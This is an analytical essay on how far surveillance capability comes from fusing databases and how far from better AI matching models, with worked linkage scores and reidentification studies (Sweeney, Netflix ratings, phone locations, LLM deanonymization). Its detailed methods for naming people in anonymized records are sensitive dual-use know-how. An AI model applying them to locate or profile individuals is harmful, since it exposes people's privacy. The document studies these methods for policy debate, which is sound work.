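# How much surveillance capability comes from combining databases and how much from better AI models

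## What data fusion and model quality mean, and how their effects can be told apart

Surveillance means gathering and using information about people to find them, follow them or learn what they do. Much of it today consists of searching existing records, such as tax files, phone locations, camera footage and social media posts. Data fusion and better models both make such searches more powerful. Data fusion means joining records about the same people from separate sources so that an investigator can search or analyze them together. Model quality is how well software reads, matches, scores or searches a fixed set of data. A "model" here can be anything from a formula that compares spellings of a name to a large language model (LLM), the type of system behind chatbots.

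Suppose an agency is looking for a man who has moved. Its file on him has his name, his date of birth and an address four years out of date, and its budget allows one purchase. It could buy another database, such as an electricity company's customer list, and look him up there. Or it could buy better software to search the records it already has, which include a caseworker's note mentioning his sister's street and a file with a newer address under a misspelled surname. Which purchase works better for one man is a matter of luck, but the difference can be measured across ten thousand such people. Lawmakers have a reason to want that measurement, because a rule that keeps databases apart and a rule that restricts software have different drawbacks.

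### Measuring capability

Surveillance capability can be measured by how many people an organization can find or profile, how accurately, how fast and at what cost per person. Accuracy itself requires two measures. Precision is the share of returned matches that are correct, and recall is the share of findable people whom the search correctly finds. Suppose an agency's records contain enough to locate 200 of the people it wants, and its software returns 50 addresses, of which 40 are right. Precision is 40 out of 50, or 80%, and recall is 40 out of 200, or 20%. Raising one usually lowers the other, because software that returns only the most likely matches makes fewer mistakes but misses more people. A vendor's claim of "90% accuracy" therefore means little unless it is clear which measure it refers to.

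Both numbers also depend on the candidate pool, the set of people or accounts searched for a match (usually called the gallery in face recognition). A bigger pool contains more candidates who closely resemble the target. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used language models to match named professional profiles with pseudonymous accounts. Recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% in a pool of 1,000 accounts to 55.2% in a pool of 89,000.

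Precision, the share of flags that are correct, also depends on the base rate, which is how common the people sought are in the population searched. Suppose an agency is looking for 100 people in a population of one million, and its software flags 90% of them and, by mistake, 1% of everyone else. It produces 90 correct flags and 9,999 false ones, so its precision is below 1% even though its error rates seem low. With a second database, the agency might narrow the pool to 10,000 people who still include all 100 targets. The same software would then produce 90 correct flags and 99 false ones, a precision of about 48%. Or the agency might search the full million using software with a false-flag rate of 0.01%, which would produce 90 correct flags and about 100 false ones. Making the pool a hundred times smaller therefore improves precision about as much as making the false-flag rate a hundred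 times lower, and an outsider who saw only the final list of names could not tell which the agency had done.

### Where data and models enter

A surveillance system works in five steps: collecting, linking, searching, inferring and acting. Collection depends mostly on data, since software can't search records that nobody holds. Agencies gather records themselves, demand them from companies or buy them. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, a July 2026 analysis of the Pentagon's use of purchased records, cites a report that US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Models also have some influence on collection, because an organization has little reason to keep a million hours of audio until a model can turn it into searchable text.

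Linking is harder to classify. Also called record linkage, it means deciding which records in two or more datasets refer to the same person. This is trivial when the datasets share an identity number, but often they don't. In *Data Silos, Dossiers, and Surveillance*, Cody Venzke (2025) of the American Civil Liberties Union gives the example of a John Henry Doe in a tax record, a John H. Doe in a Social Security record and a John Doe in a state Medicaid file, who may or may not be the same man. Software then has to rely on quasi-identifiers, which are details such as a birth date or postal code that don't identify anyone alone but can in combination. If one dataset has no names, linking it to one that does is called reidentification, which means finding out who a nameless record or account belongs to. The outside information used for the match is called auxiliary data, and sometimes a very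 small amount is enough. In *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, the journalist James Ball (2026) points out that connecting a TikTok account to a shop just once for a discount ties the account to a real identity for anyone who buys the resulting data. Making that link requires buying the data, but the software needs almost no intelligence.

Language models make data fusion and model quality harder to separate. According to Just Security, older platforms joined datasets by finding a shared identifier, such as a name or telephone number, while an LLM can identify a person from the substance and style of their writing. Better software thus does some of the joining itself. The clearest way to separate the two is to count the records a searcher can reach as data, and how well the software matches them as model quality. The records need not be in one database. According to the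 news site MeriTalk, a July 2026 study by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington policy group, found similar dangers in a single database and in a federated one, where records stay with their agencies and a query runs across all of them.

Whether a task calls for searching or inferring depends on the question. In Schneier on Security's *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* (2023), the security technologist Bruce Schneier imagines a query for pairs of phones that moved toward each other, switched off, and came back on an hour later while moving apart, a sign of a secret meeting. Given location records for every phone, a programmer could write that search with ordinary database tools. Schneier also imagines asking who has talked about a given topic in the past month and whether somebody told a particular person to do what they did. Those questions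 need software that can interpret conversations, and more location records would not help. Inference goes further than search by drawing conclusions that appear nowhere in the records, such as a person's likely politics.

Combining more data or upgrading the AI model can also make results worse. The Carnegie Council's guide *Data Fusion & Surveillance* warns that each added data point creates more chances for a false connection. StateScoop, a news site on government technology, summarized a report in which AI tools improved record matching but also created inaccurate matches, through reasoning that officials could not inspect. Someone therefore has to check precision rather than assume that capability rises with every database joined or software upgrade.

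Acting is the step in which an officer knocks on a door, stops a payment or refuses a visa. Officers can use data and models to decide where to act, but neither increases the number of officers.

### A worked example

The marginal contribution of one input, either data or the model, is how much capability changes when an organization improves that input and holds the other fixed. The table below gives invented figures for the share of wanted people that an agency finds under four arrangements.

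| | Separate data | Fused data |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak model** | 1% | 30% |
| **Strong model** | 10% | 60% |

Moving from the worst cell to the best gains 59 percentage points, and the share credited to data depends on which improvement comes first. If the agency joins its databases first, it goes from 1% to 30%, a gain of 29 points, and the better model then adds 30. If it buys the model first, it goes from 1% to 10%, a gain of 9 points, and joining the databases then adds 50. Data therefore accounts for 49% of the total gain in the first order and 85% in the second, even though the agency, the databases and the software are the same in both calculations.

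The discrepancy is exactly 21 points. Fusion alone adds 29 points and the strong model alone adds 9, which sum to 38. The other 21 appear only when both are present, so they are credited to whichever input is added last. Averaging the two orders gives 39.5 points to data and 19.5 to the model. Economists call this average the Shapley value, a standard rule for dividing a joint gain among its contributors. It is a fair convention, but it splits the 21 points equally, and no fact about the agency makes an equal split the correct one.

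A single percentage therefore cannot answer the question when each input magnifies the other. In the extreme case, where capability is simply data multiplied by model quality, asking what share is due to data is like asking what share of a field's area is due to its length. The comparison also depends on the choice of scale, and an advocate could correctly use either percentage points or ratios. In the table, fusion adds more percentage points with the strong model (50, against 29 with the weak one), but it multiplies the number of people found by only 6 with the strong model, against 30 with the weak one.

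The steps also have no common unit. "Fused" might mean two databases or twenty, and "strong" might mean last year's software or the product of a decade's research. A comparison is useful once it names a starting point and a specific change. An agency in the top left cell with money for one purchase should buy data. An agency whose databases are already joined gains 30 points from a better model and has nothing left to gain from fusion. A legislature facing an agency that has both would remove 50 points of capability by separating the databases or 30 by taking away the strong model, and it should use those figures rather than the average.

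### New ability and lower cost

The table leaves out cost, which may be much of what has changed. A technology can let investigators get a result that no number of skilled people could have got from the same records, or it can lower the cost of a result that skilled people could already get. Lermen and colleagues say their system mostly lowers cost. It uses clues a skilled investigator would recognize, and it costs $1 to $4 per profile, while a person might need hours.

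Making surveillance cheaper can matter as much as making it reveal new kinds of facts, and the best argument for this comes from law. Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, estimated what it costs American federal agents to track a suspect's car. Covert pursuit takes five cars and costs about $275 an hour. A radio beeper, which two agents follow from a single car, costs about $105 an hour. A GPS device needs agents only for installation and removal, and over 28 days it costs 36 cents an hour. Four weeks of tracking therefore costs $240 with GPS, compared with $184,800 for covert pursuit. GPS reveals no new kind of fact, since the five cars would have recorded the same journeys, but at $240 the police no longer need to reserve tracking for a few important suspects. Bankston and Soltani proposed that courts treat a method as a new intrusion on privacy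 when it is at least ten times cheaper than its predecessor, though they admitted that the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary. GPS easily meets this threshold and beepers do not, which is consistent with how the US Supreme Court treated the two.

GPS tracking is a cheaper way to collect data, and is neither data fusion nor a better model. The estimates cover only collection, not the labor of reviewing the data. Language models make that review cheaper. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), a survey of eight years of language-model progress, reports that the price of feeding text to OpenAI's models fell from $60 per million tokens (fragments of words) for GPT-3 in 2020 to $1 for a budget model in 2026. It also reports that performance that counted as top-class 2 to 12 months ago now costs about a fifth of the top model's price.

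As a rough estimate, if an investigator needs five hours per person, at the $50 an hour that Bankston and Soltani use for a federal agent, profiling a million people costs $250 million and occupies about 1,900 agents for a year. At $4 a profile, it costs $4 million. At the higher price, an agency would have to choose whom to profile. A tool that lets investigators do nothing new with any single target can therefore still let them profile a whole population, and a study that reports only recall will not measure this change.

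### Three views of the bottleneck

People who worry about surveillance disagree about which input is scarce. Civil liberties groups in the United States tend to say it is joined databases, because governments already hold a great deal about nearly everyone, in separate places and for separate purposes. *Government Databases*, published by the privacy research center EPIC, says that "combining data points" can reveal details of a life that no single database could. A March 2025 executive order told federal agencies to share and consolidate their unclassified records. Venzke expects this to produce dossiers with hundreds of data points on each person, open to officials who previously saw only what their own work required. The digital-rights group EFF adds that many of these records were kept apart for good reason, to stop one branch of government from using another's files to punish people.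 On this view, the protection that matters is data separation, meaning legal or technical barriers that stop anyone from joining datasets or searching them together. The view's weak point, which Venzke himself documents, is that joining databases is hard. California's unemployment system froze or delayed payments to millions of people, often because its matching failed on typos, nicknames and hyphens. Permission to combine files is much less useful without software that can match them.

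Others hold that the data has existed for years but the ability to make sense of it was missing. Schneier on Security argued in December 2023 that phones and credit cards already allowed mass tracking of movements and purchases, but that listening to conversations still required a person, a limit AI would remove. Elly Rostoum, in an article for the think tank CEPA, gives the example of a linguist who understands all 22 Arabic dialects. Such a person is so rare that an intelligence agency must save them for important targets, while a model that does the same work is limited only by computing power and storage. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, took this position in a dispute with the Pentagon over whether Anthropic's models could be used for domestic surveillance. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that powerful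 AI can assemble "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and at massive scale.

That sentence is about data as much as about models. The government must first have access to the scattered records, and Amodei's statement gives as its example the detailed records of movements and web browsing that the government may buy without a warrant. Some versions of the argument also overstate the novelty. In The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026), the computer scientist David Bader says that building profiles of millions of Americans from billions of data points used to be computationally impractical. But Just Security recounts that well before language models, intelligence agencies were fusing location, financial and browsing data on platforms such as Palantir's Gotham and using it to work out people's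 daily routines and associates. Those platforms could not take in unsorted text without analysts to categorize it. That claim is narrower than Bader's and better supported. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* suggests that the new tools may matter as much to surveillance as the public's adoption of the unencrypted internet in the 1990s, but this is an informed guess, because the same investigation found that intelligence agencies use the tools almost entirely in secret.

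A third camp thinks surveillance capability depends mainly on labor and organization, rather than on data or AI models. The political scientist Minxin Pei studied China's security apparatus through local government yearbooks, and says in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024) that it relies more on labor and organization than on face recognition or big data. Pei estimates that general informants make up 0.7 to 1.1% of the population, or roughly 10 to 15 million people, most of them unpaid. On politically sensitive dates, local authorities may assign five people to watch one target. Pei argues that countries that import Chinese cameras will not reach the same level of control because they do not import the informants. Pei grants that technology has greatly strengthened the system and that outsiders know little about how its high-tech side works, so that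 side may matter more than the yearbooks show. The argument is also stronger for staff who watch targets in person than for staff who read, translate and sort, because software can replace the latter much more easily.

Legal authority also belongs to this third view, though it works differently from labor. Since a 2018 Supreme Court decision, US agencies have needed a warrant to compel a phone company to hand over a week of someone's location history. Agencies maintain that this rule does not cover buying similar records from data brokers. The law here controls access to data. It could also restrict the use of models, but Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) found few laws that limit what the government may do with AI, which is partly why Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over contract terms. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Axios that the department already has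 enough policy to avoid a regulatory vacuum. Legal authority is less a rival to data and models than a limit on which cell of the invented table an agency may occupy.

### What would count as evidence

These views lead to different predictions. If joined data is the bottleneck, adding a dataset while keeping the software the same should raise recall sharply, and running a new model on the old, separate files should help little. If models are the bottleneck, newer software should find many more people in records that an agency has held for years, or find the same people at a small fraction of the cost. If staff and law are the bottleneck, an agency could improve both its data and its models and still locate about as many people as before, with unread flags piling up, until it hired more officers or a court or legislature changed what it was allowed to do.

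Experiments can test the first two predictions directly, because a researcher can rerun one system with a component swapped out. They provide very little evidence about the third, because laboratory tests don't require anyone to find a person. Working systems, such as the US government's matching of taxpayer addresses for immigration enforcement, do involve officers and judges, but their inputs tend to change together. One federal official quoted by Venzke described a central data repository as something the government needs for its "AI-first strategy." If an agency joins its databases and installs new software in the same year, a before-and-after count shows only the combined effect. The most informative cases in the field are those where only the data or only the software changes, as when a court order cuts off a dataset while the software stays in place, or the software is upgraded while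 the data stays the same.

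## Linking ordinary records: what an extra field adds and what a better matcher adds

Record linkage suits comparisons of data with models because researchers can change one input at a time. They can link two files, then hide a field and link them again with the same software, or they can run new software on the same fields. *The Person Identification Validation System (PVS)* (Wagner and Layne, 2014) traces the term to 1946, when the American official H. L. Dunn wrote that every person creates a "Book of Life" from birth to death, and that record linkage assembles its pages. The statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published the standard method in 1969.

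### How the Fellegi–Sunter method scores a pair

An analyst compares two records field by field and works out how much each agreement raises the odds that they describe the same person. This requires two probabilities for each field. The first, m, is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. It is below 1 because people move, marry and make typing errors. The second, u, is the chance that the field agrees when the records belong to different people. *Accuracy of Probabilistic Linkage Using the Enhanced Matching System for Public Health* (Aldridge, Shaji and colleagues, 2015) gives month of birth as an example. Two strangers share a birth month about one time in 12, so u is about 0.08, while a typical m is 0.9.

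If the field agrees, the pair's score rises by log2(m/u). If it disagrees, the score changes by log2((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative. Month of birth therefore adds about 3.4 bits when it agrees and subtracts about 3.2 when it disagrees, while a missing value leaves the score unchanged. Each additional bit doubles the odds of a match.

The analyst then sets two thresholds. Pairs above the upper one count as links, pairs below the lower one count as non-links, and a person reviews those in between. The US Census Bureau normally uses a single threshold and skips the review. Analysts can estimate m and u from experience, or use software that estimates which pairs match, recalculates m and u from that estimate, and repeats both steps until the values stop changing significantly.

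### A search among 330 million people

Suppose an agency holds one record and wants to find the same person in a file of 330 million people, roughly the population of the United States. Before any comparison, the odds that a given entry is the right one are 1 to 330 million, or −28.3 bits. The probabilities below are illustrative.

| Field | m | u | Bits if it agrees | Bits if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
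| Surname | 0.95 | 0.001 | +9.89 | −4.32 |
| Birth date | 0.97 | 1/25,000 | +14.57 | −5.06 |
| Sex | 0.99 | 0.5 | +0.99 | −5.64 |
| Postal code | 0.80 | 1/30,000 | +14.55 | −2.32 |

An entry that agrees on surname, birth date and sex scores about 25.4 bits. That is 2.9 bits short of even odds, so the chance that it is the right person is only about 12%. The chance is low because about 6.6 strangers in a population of this size would share all three details by coincidence. If the postal code also agrees, the expected number of such strangers falls to 0.0002 and the probability of a correct match rises above 99.9%.

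Now suppose the agency keeps the three fields and instead buys software that never misses an agreement because of a typing error. Every m becomes 1, and the probability rises from 12% to 13%. Recall also improves, from 91% to 100%, because all true pairs now agree on all three fields. But the software cannot remove the 6.6 strangers, because they really do have the same surname, birth date and sex.

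Software can get more from the same fields by accounting for how common each value is, and Wagner and Layne say analysts often do this. The three fields give a probability of about 93% if one person in 100,000 has the surname, but about 1% if one in 100 has it. This needs no new data, but it helps only with people who have unusual names.

An extra field can also mislead. If the person has moved and the postal codes differ, the probability that the records belong to the same person drops from 12% to about 3%. The Census Bureau reduces this problem with more data. Its reference list keeps addresses from several years of federal files.

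The larger the pool of records, the more strongly two records must agree to count as a match. Under the formula that Aldridge and colleagues use, the threshold for 99% precision in this example would be about 34.9 bits, which the four fields pass and the three fields do not. Their study linked two files of a few thousand records each, and its threshold was 19.98 bits. Moving from those files to a national population raises the threshold by about 15 bits, slightly more than the postal code contributes.

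All of this assumes that the fields are independent, meaning that different people who agree on one field are no more likely than others to agree on the next. That isn't true within families. People in the same household always share a postal code and often a surname, so agreement on both is weaker evidence than the sum of the two suggests. If one in 50 non-matching people within a postal code shares the surname, rather than one in 1,000, the surname is worth 5.6 bits there instead of 9.9. In the extreme case, same-sex twins living at one address agree on all four fields, and the formula would give a probability of over 99.9% that they are one person. A first name usually separates them, and the Census Bureau also compares suffixes such as "Junior" to tell fathers from sons.

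Family ties can also help link records. When the Census Bureau's software has linked only some members of a household, it looks for the rest at addresses where their relatives have lived. Wagner and Layne report that this step linked almost 2 million records from the 2010 census that every earlier search had missed.

### Hiding a field from the same software

The largest test of what a field adds comes from the same bureau. In *Estimating Record Linkage False Match Rate for the Person Identification Validation System*, Layne, Wagner and Rothhaas (2014) removed the verified Social Security numbers from 53 million Medicare records and had the software find each person again in a national reference list. Using name, birth date, sex and address, it linked 52.4 million records and got 2,585 wrong, a false match rate of 0.005%. Without the address, it linked 49.4 million and got 129,480 wrong,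 or 0.262%. Adding the address cut the false match rate by a factor of about 50 and reduced the share of people left unlinked from 6.9% to 1.2%.

The search without addresses required a higher score on the remaining fields, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the address. The higher requirement should have prevented some false matches, and it probably caused some of the missed links. The address may therefore add more to precision and less to recall than these figures suggest.

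The same software did much worse with poor data. Layne and colleagues repeated the test on a commercial vendor's records, which lacked the day of birth. Without addresses, 4.2% of the links were wrong, 16 times the Medicare rate. With addresses, 0.185% were wrong. Unless such records come with good addresses, an agency that buys them gets much less from them than the number of people covered would suggest.

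Aldridge and colleagues ran a smaller test on English tuberculosis records, using National Health Service (NHS) numbers to identify which pairs of records belonged to the same patient. Without those numbers, the software found 97.1% of the true pairs, and 99.3% when it also had addresses. The test covered only patients with a valid NHS number in both files, and most laboratory records had none. Of the records without a number, 68% also lacked a postal code, compared with 7% of the records in the test. Patients born abroad or with a history of problems such as homelessness were more likely to lack a number, so the test provides the least evidence about how accurately the software links their records.

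These results suggest that a shared identity number matters less than expected when both files contain accurate names, birth dates and addresses. A law that only stopped agencies from sharing identity numbers would therefore do little to stop them from linking accurate and complete administrative files. The number matters more when those details are incomplete. *Early mortality experience in a large military cohort* cites studies in which the US index of deaths identified 87.0% to 97.9% of people who had died, and the Social Security number was the most important factor.

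Better matching rules can make up for some bad data. *Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data when applying a pseudonymisation algorithm* attributes most of the errors in its English hospital records to missing or incorrect NHS numbers and postal codes. It notes that probabilistic matching could link two records with different NHS numbers if everything else agreed. The fixed rules then in use did not allow this. The improvement comes entirely from software, but it requires other fields to compare.

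### Changing the software on the same fields

Most Fellegi–Sunter programs compare names by their spelling. On one common scale, "Robert" and "Roberta" have a similarity of 0.97, although they are probably different people, while "Robert" and its nickname "Bob" score 0.50. Language models offer a way to avoid this problem because their training text contains many names in several forms.

Asking a large model about every possible pair of records would be far too expensive. Layne and colleagues give the example of comparing 300 million records with 1.2 billion. *In-context Clustering-based Entity Resolution with Large Language Models* (Fu, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2025) gives a price of $0.15 per million tokens for a cheap OpenAI model. At that price and 100 tokens a pair, the comparison would cost about $5 trillion. Practical systems first narrow the candidates with a quick method, such as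 comparing only records with the same birth year, and then compare the remaining pairs carefully.

Dasanaike (2026) built a matcher of this kind, EnsembleLink, from small language models that run on an ordinary computer. One model converts each record into a list of numbers, so that records with similar meanings end up close together, while a separate search looks for shared runs of letters. Together they produce a shortlist of a few dozen possible matches. Another model then reads the query alongside each possible match and scores the pair. In a test that matched California political candidates to a voter file, EnsembleLink chose the right voter 99% of the time, compared with 23% for the Fellegi–Sunter program fastLink. For example, it correctly matched Tony Daysog to Anthony Honda Daysog.

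This large gap between matchers nearly disappeared in a later test with better fields. Dasanaike (October 2026) searched a million voter records for North Carolina voters who had changed address, using separate name fields and a birth year, in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*. The results below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and reach 100 only when both are perfect.

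| Task | fastLink | EnsembleLink |
|---|---|---|
| North Carolina voters, name and birth year | 96.7 | 97.5 |
| People, organizations and places, six languages to English | 5.5 | 75.9 |
| Place names, six languages to English, name only | 8.5 | 70.1 |
| The same place names, with country and region | 32.3 | 95.1 |
| Wikipedia article openings, six languages to English | 0.0 | 99.5 |

On the voters, the language models add less than one point. The California and North Carolina tests differ in several ways, including a repaired version of fastLink in the later one, so the difference in scores can't all be attributed to the birth year. But a plain comparison of spellings scored 96.9 on the North Carolina voters, which left little room for a better matcher to improve the result.

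The place-name results fill in the previous section's two-by-two table with real data. Adding country and region improves fastLink by 24 points and EnsembleLink by 25. Switching from fastLink to EnsembleLink, the better matcher, adds 62 points without those fields and 63 with them. The better matcher therefore adds more than twice as much as the extra fields, and using both adds only about one point beyond the sum of their separate gains. This is good evidence that models can matter more than data when two files use different scripts, although an agency looking for people would face many more duplicate names than one looking for towns.

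Two details make the cross-language results less impressive. The names of people and organizations come from Wikidata, a public database of notable entities, so the models may have seen both versions of a name in training and may do worse on private individuals. Converting the foreign names to Latin letters and comparing spellings scored 35.0 on the same task, so adding that simple step to the older approach would close over two fifths of the gap.

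Dasanaike also altered voter records one way at a time to see where language models help. The models had no clear advantage on light misspellings, missing values or dropped middle names, and the older programs led by four to six points on nicknames. EnsembleLink was clearly better when first and last names were swapped, the surname came first in a single field, or the script was different. The programs' scores converged as more fields were added. But extra fields did not always help. When half the surnames had changed, as they might after marriage, fastLink with the full record required agreement on every field and found none of the people whose surnames had changed.

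Newer language models make little difference in easy cases. Replacing the models inside EnsembleLink changed its score on North Carolina voters by less than a point. In the earlier paper, an English-only model matched California candidates as well as a multilingual one, but it was 31% accurate on the names of foreign political parties, while the multilingual model was 84% accurate.

The October paper also tests inference by using names to guess the race of Florida voters. The usual statistical method combines census tables of surnames with the racial makeup of a neighborhood or county. It was right for 68.2% of voters when given a surname and county, and for 78.0% when also given first and middle names. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash scored 76.0% and 83.8% on the same inputs. The extra names added 8 to 10 percentage points, and the better model added 6 to 8. Each added less when the other was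 already present, because the model could infer from a surname some of what the older method needed a first name to infer.

### From prepared pairs to a search of millions

In India, a person's name may change order, lose its spaces or gain an honorific from one document to the next. Chourasia, Kapoor and Patil (2026), in *Structure-Guided Entity Resolution*, trained a version of Meta's language model Llama 3 8B to check identities for Dream11, a fantasy sports company. They first trained it to split 10,000 names into first, middle and last parts, and then to predict whether two names belonged to the same person. On 50,000 pairs of names from real identity checks, it was right 99.02% of the time. A standard measure of spelling differences scored 57.4%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 85.4% with instructions and a few examples but no special training.

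Every method used the same two names, so this large gain came from software alone. But the task was to check whether two given documents match, which is much easier than finding one person in a population. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that roughly 80 to 85% of the test pairs were true matches, so a program that always answered "yes" would have done almost as well as GPT-4o.

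The same figures imply that the Indian model wrongly accepted about 0.2% of the non-matching pairs in the test. In a search, nearly every pair is a non-match. At that error rate, a search for one person among a million others would return about 2,000 strangers, and the model's precision would fall from 99.95% to about 0.05%. The number of strangers would probably be lower, because the non-matching names in an identity check are likely to resemble each other more than two random names do. But some strangers would have exactly the same name as the target, and no name matcher can distinguish them from the target without a birth date or an address.

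Dasanaike measured the effect of pool size by searching for 1,000 North Carolina voters with the same fields and software. EnsembleLink picked the wrong person 0.1% of the time among 10,000 records and 2.4% of the time among a million. That test also favored the matcher, because every voter was in the pool. In another test, Dasanaike removed the correct record for a fifth of the voters. EnsembleLink linked 6.5% of those people to someone else, compared with 1.8% for fastLink. EnsembleLink is therefore riskier than fastLink when many people on a list are absent from the database, as can happen when officials check voters against citizenship records. When the names were in different scripts, EnsembleLink falsely linked 33.6% of the queries that had no true match.

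An agency may not be able to tell how often this happens. The Census Bureau paper *Automatically Estimating Record Linkage False Match Rates* (2007) argues that it is probably impossible in general to estimate both false matches and missed matches without examples whose true answers are known. Layne and colleagues could count their errors because they had Social Security numbers to check against. Agencies whose files share no such number most need a clever matcher, but they would have to find the true matches for a sample of records some other way.

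## Naming people in "anonymous" records with simple methods

The record linkage described so far starts with a name in both files. Organizations often remove names before they publish or sell records, so anyone trying to reidentify the people in them has to use the remaining details. The best-known studies of this problem matched records exactly or used short scoring formulas, so their results give a rough idea of how well people can be identified from combined data with only simple software.

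### Birth date, sex and postal code

In 1997 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found the medical record of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts, in hospital data that contained no names. She took his birth date, sex and postal code from a public voter list and looked for the same three details in the hospital file. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) explains why this can work. The voter list covered five postal codes, which allows 365,000 combinations of postal code, sex and birth date over a century, but it held only 54,805 voters. If each voter were equally likely to have any of those combinations, about 86% of them would share theirs with nobody else on the list.

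The Data Privacy Lab's *Identifiability Project* gives Sweeney's national estimate that the same three details (postal code, sex and birth date) probably made 87% of Americans unique, or 216 million of 248 million people. The share drops to 53% if the town replaces the postal code, and to 18% if the county does. Golle's *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* repeated the exercise with the 2000 census and got 63% for the original three details. The 87% and 63% figures are both estimates, because the census publishes people's ages but not their birth dates.

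If λ other people are expected to share the details in a person's record, the chance that the person is unique is about e^−λ. A searcher who picks at random among everyone with those details is right with probability (1 − e^−λ)/λ. This is higher than the chance of uniqueness because a guess between two candidates still succeeds half the time. Suppose, as in the previous section, that two people have a 1 in 25,000 chance of sharing a birth date. A resident of a postal code with 30,000 people then shares a birth date and sex with about 0.6 others on average, so the resident has a 55% chance of being unique and the searcher's pick has a 75% chance of being right. In a postal code with 5,000 residents, these chances rise to 90% and 95%.

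In *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (2019), Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye put the chance that Weld was unique at 58%, which gave Sweeney's match a 77% chance of being correct. If the hospital file had also listed the number of children, and Weld had five, the chance would have been 99.8%. They also estimated that 15 demographic details would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique. The paper's abstract applies that number to all Americans, but the calculation covers only Massachusetts.

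### Movie ratings and phone locations

Records of behavior can single people out without any demographic details. In 2006 Netflix published 100 million movie ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without their names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. The company said customers probably couldn't reliably find even their own records, because it had released only a sample and altered some of the data. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets*, showed that someone who knows a few of a subscriber's ratings can usually find that subscriber's record.

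Narayanan and Shmatikov's program compares the ratings the searcher knows with every record in the file. A record gets points for each rating and date close to the known ones, with more points for obscure films. Each film is weighted by 1 divided by the logarithm of the number of people who rated it, so a film with 100 raters counts 2.5 times as much as one with 100,000. The program accepts the top record only if it beats the runner-up by more than 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores. Otherwise it reports no match. When Narayanan and Shmatikov deleted the target's record and searched again, the program usually reported no match, as it should.

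The program singled out 99% of records when given eight ratings, two of them possibly wrong, and dates accurate to within 14 days. With only two ratings and dates accurate to within three days, it still singled out 68%. Part of this success came from the method. An earlier attack on another set of movie ratings used an average of 29 ratings per user and could not handle imprecise information. In 2026, Lermen and colleagues still used the Netflix method as a baseline for language models.

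Phone locations single people out in the same way. In *Unique in the Crowd*, de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues (2013) studied 1.5 million mobile phone users whose locations were recorded hourly, and only to the nearest antenna. Four random points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of them. The figure varies with how people use their phones. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* reports that four points single out nearly 75% of users in Shenzhen, China, and that adding more points never raises the share above about 80%.

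Critics of these studies argued that people would be harder to single out in a larger population. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) estimates that four points would still single out 93% of 60 million people. That estimate relies on a model, and the provable minimum is only 22% with four points and 87% with five.

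An experiment on a US health survey comes closer to isolating the effect of data, because the researchers removed fields and reran the same algorithm. *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets* reports that a standard machine-learning method matched about 95% of roughly 4,700 adults across different days of the week, using their recorded physical activity and demographic details. With age and sex as the only demographic details, it matched 32%.

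### From a unique record to a name

None of these percentages is the share of people a searcher could name. To name someone, the searcher also needs a second file that contains names, includes the same person and agrees on the details. The 2013 phone study named nobody. It measured how often a searcher who already knew four places and times for a person could pick out that person's record.

Sweeney's team tested how many volunteers could be named in the Personal Genome Project, where people publish their genetic and health data. According to Schneier (2013), in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*, 579 of the 1,130 volunteers the team reviewed had given their postal code, birth date and sex. The team used voter rolls and other public records to put names to 241 of those 579, or 42%. The project confirmed 97% of the names, counting nicknames as correct, so the team correctly named about 234 people.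 That is 21% of the volunteers reviewed, although the same three details make between 63% and 87% of Americans unique.

Narayanan and Shmatikov got names for Netflix records from the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where people post reviews publicly. They found the Netflix records of known IMDb users and inferred their apparent political views. This proved that named auxiliary data existed for some subscribers, but not how many of the 480,189 had posted enough reviews for a searcher to find them. Photographs can also link a record to a name. *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* recounts how researchers recovered the taxi IDs in a poorly anonymized set of New York trips. Paparazzi pictures often show a cab's ID, so anyone with both the pictures and the trip data could track where a celebrity went.

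Some statisticians and companies argue that even an apparent match proves little, because published files are usually incomplete. Suppose a health insurer releases 1,000 of its 100,000 customer records, and an employer finds exactly one that fits an employee. The insurer can say that the employee might be among the 99,000 customers it left out, and that the record might belong to someone else with the same details. Rocher and colleagues built a model that addresses this argument. From as little as 1% of a population, it learns how common each detail is and which details tend to occur together, then estimates whether a given record is unique in the whole population. In tests on US census data, 5.3% of the records that the model rated more than 95% likely to be unique were not. Here better software adds no candidates, but it improves precision without new data by helping the searcher judge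 which matches to trust.

Another objection is that the famous attacks succeeded because the data had hardly any protection. The Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* calls Sweeney's work important but denies that it discredits de-identification (removing identifying details from records). The usual method under US health privacy rules would have blocked the search for Weld, since it removes the day and month of birth and shortens the postal code. El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011), in *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*, found 14 published attacks, only two of them on data that met an existing standard. Of those two, the attack on health records succeeded for 0.013% of people.

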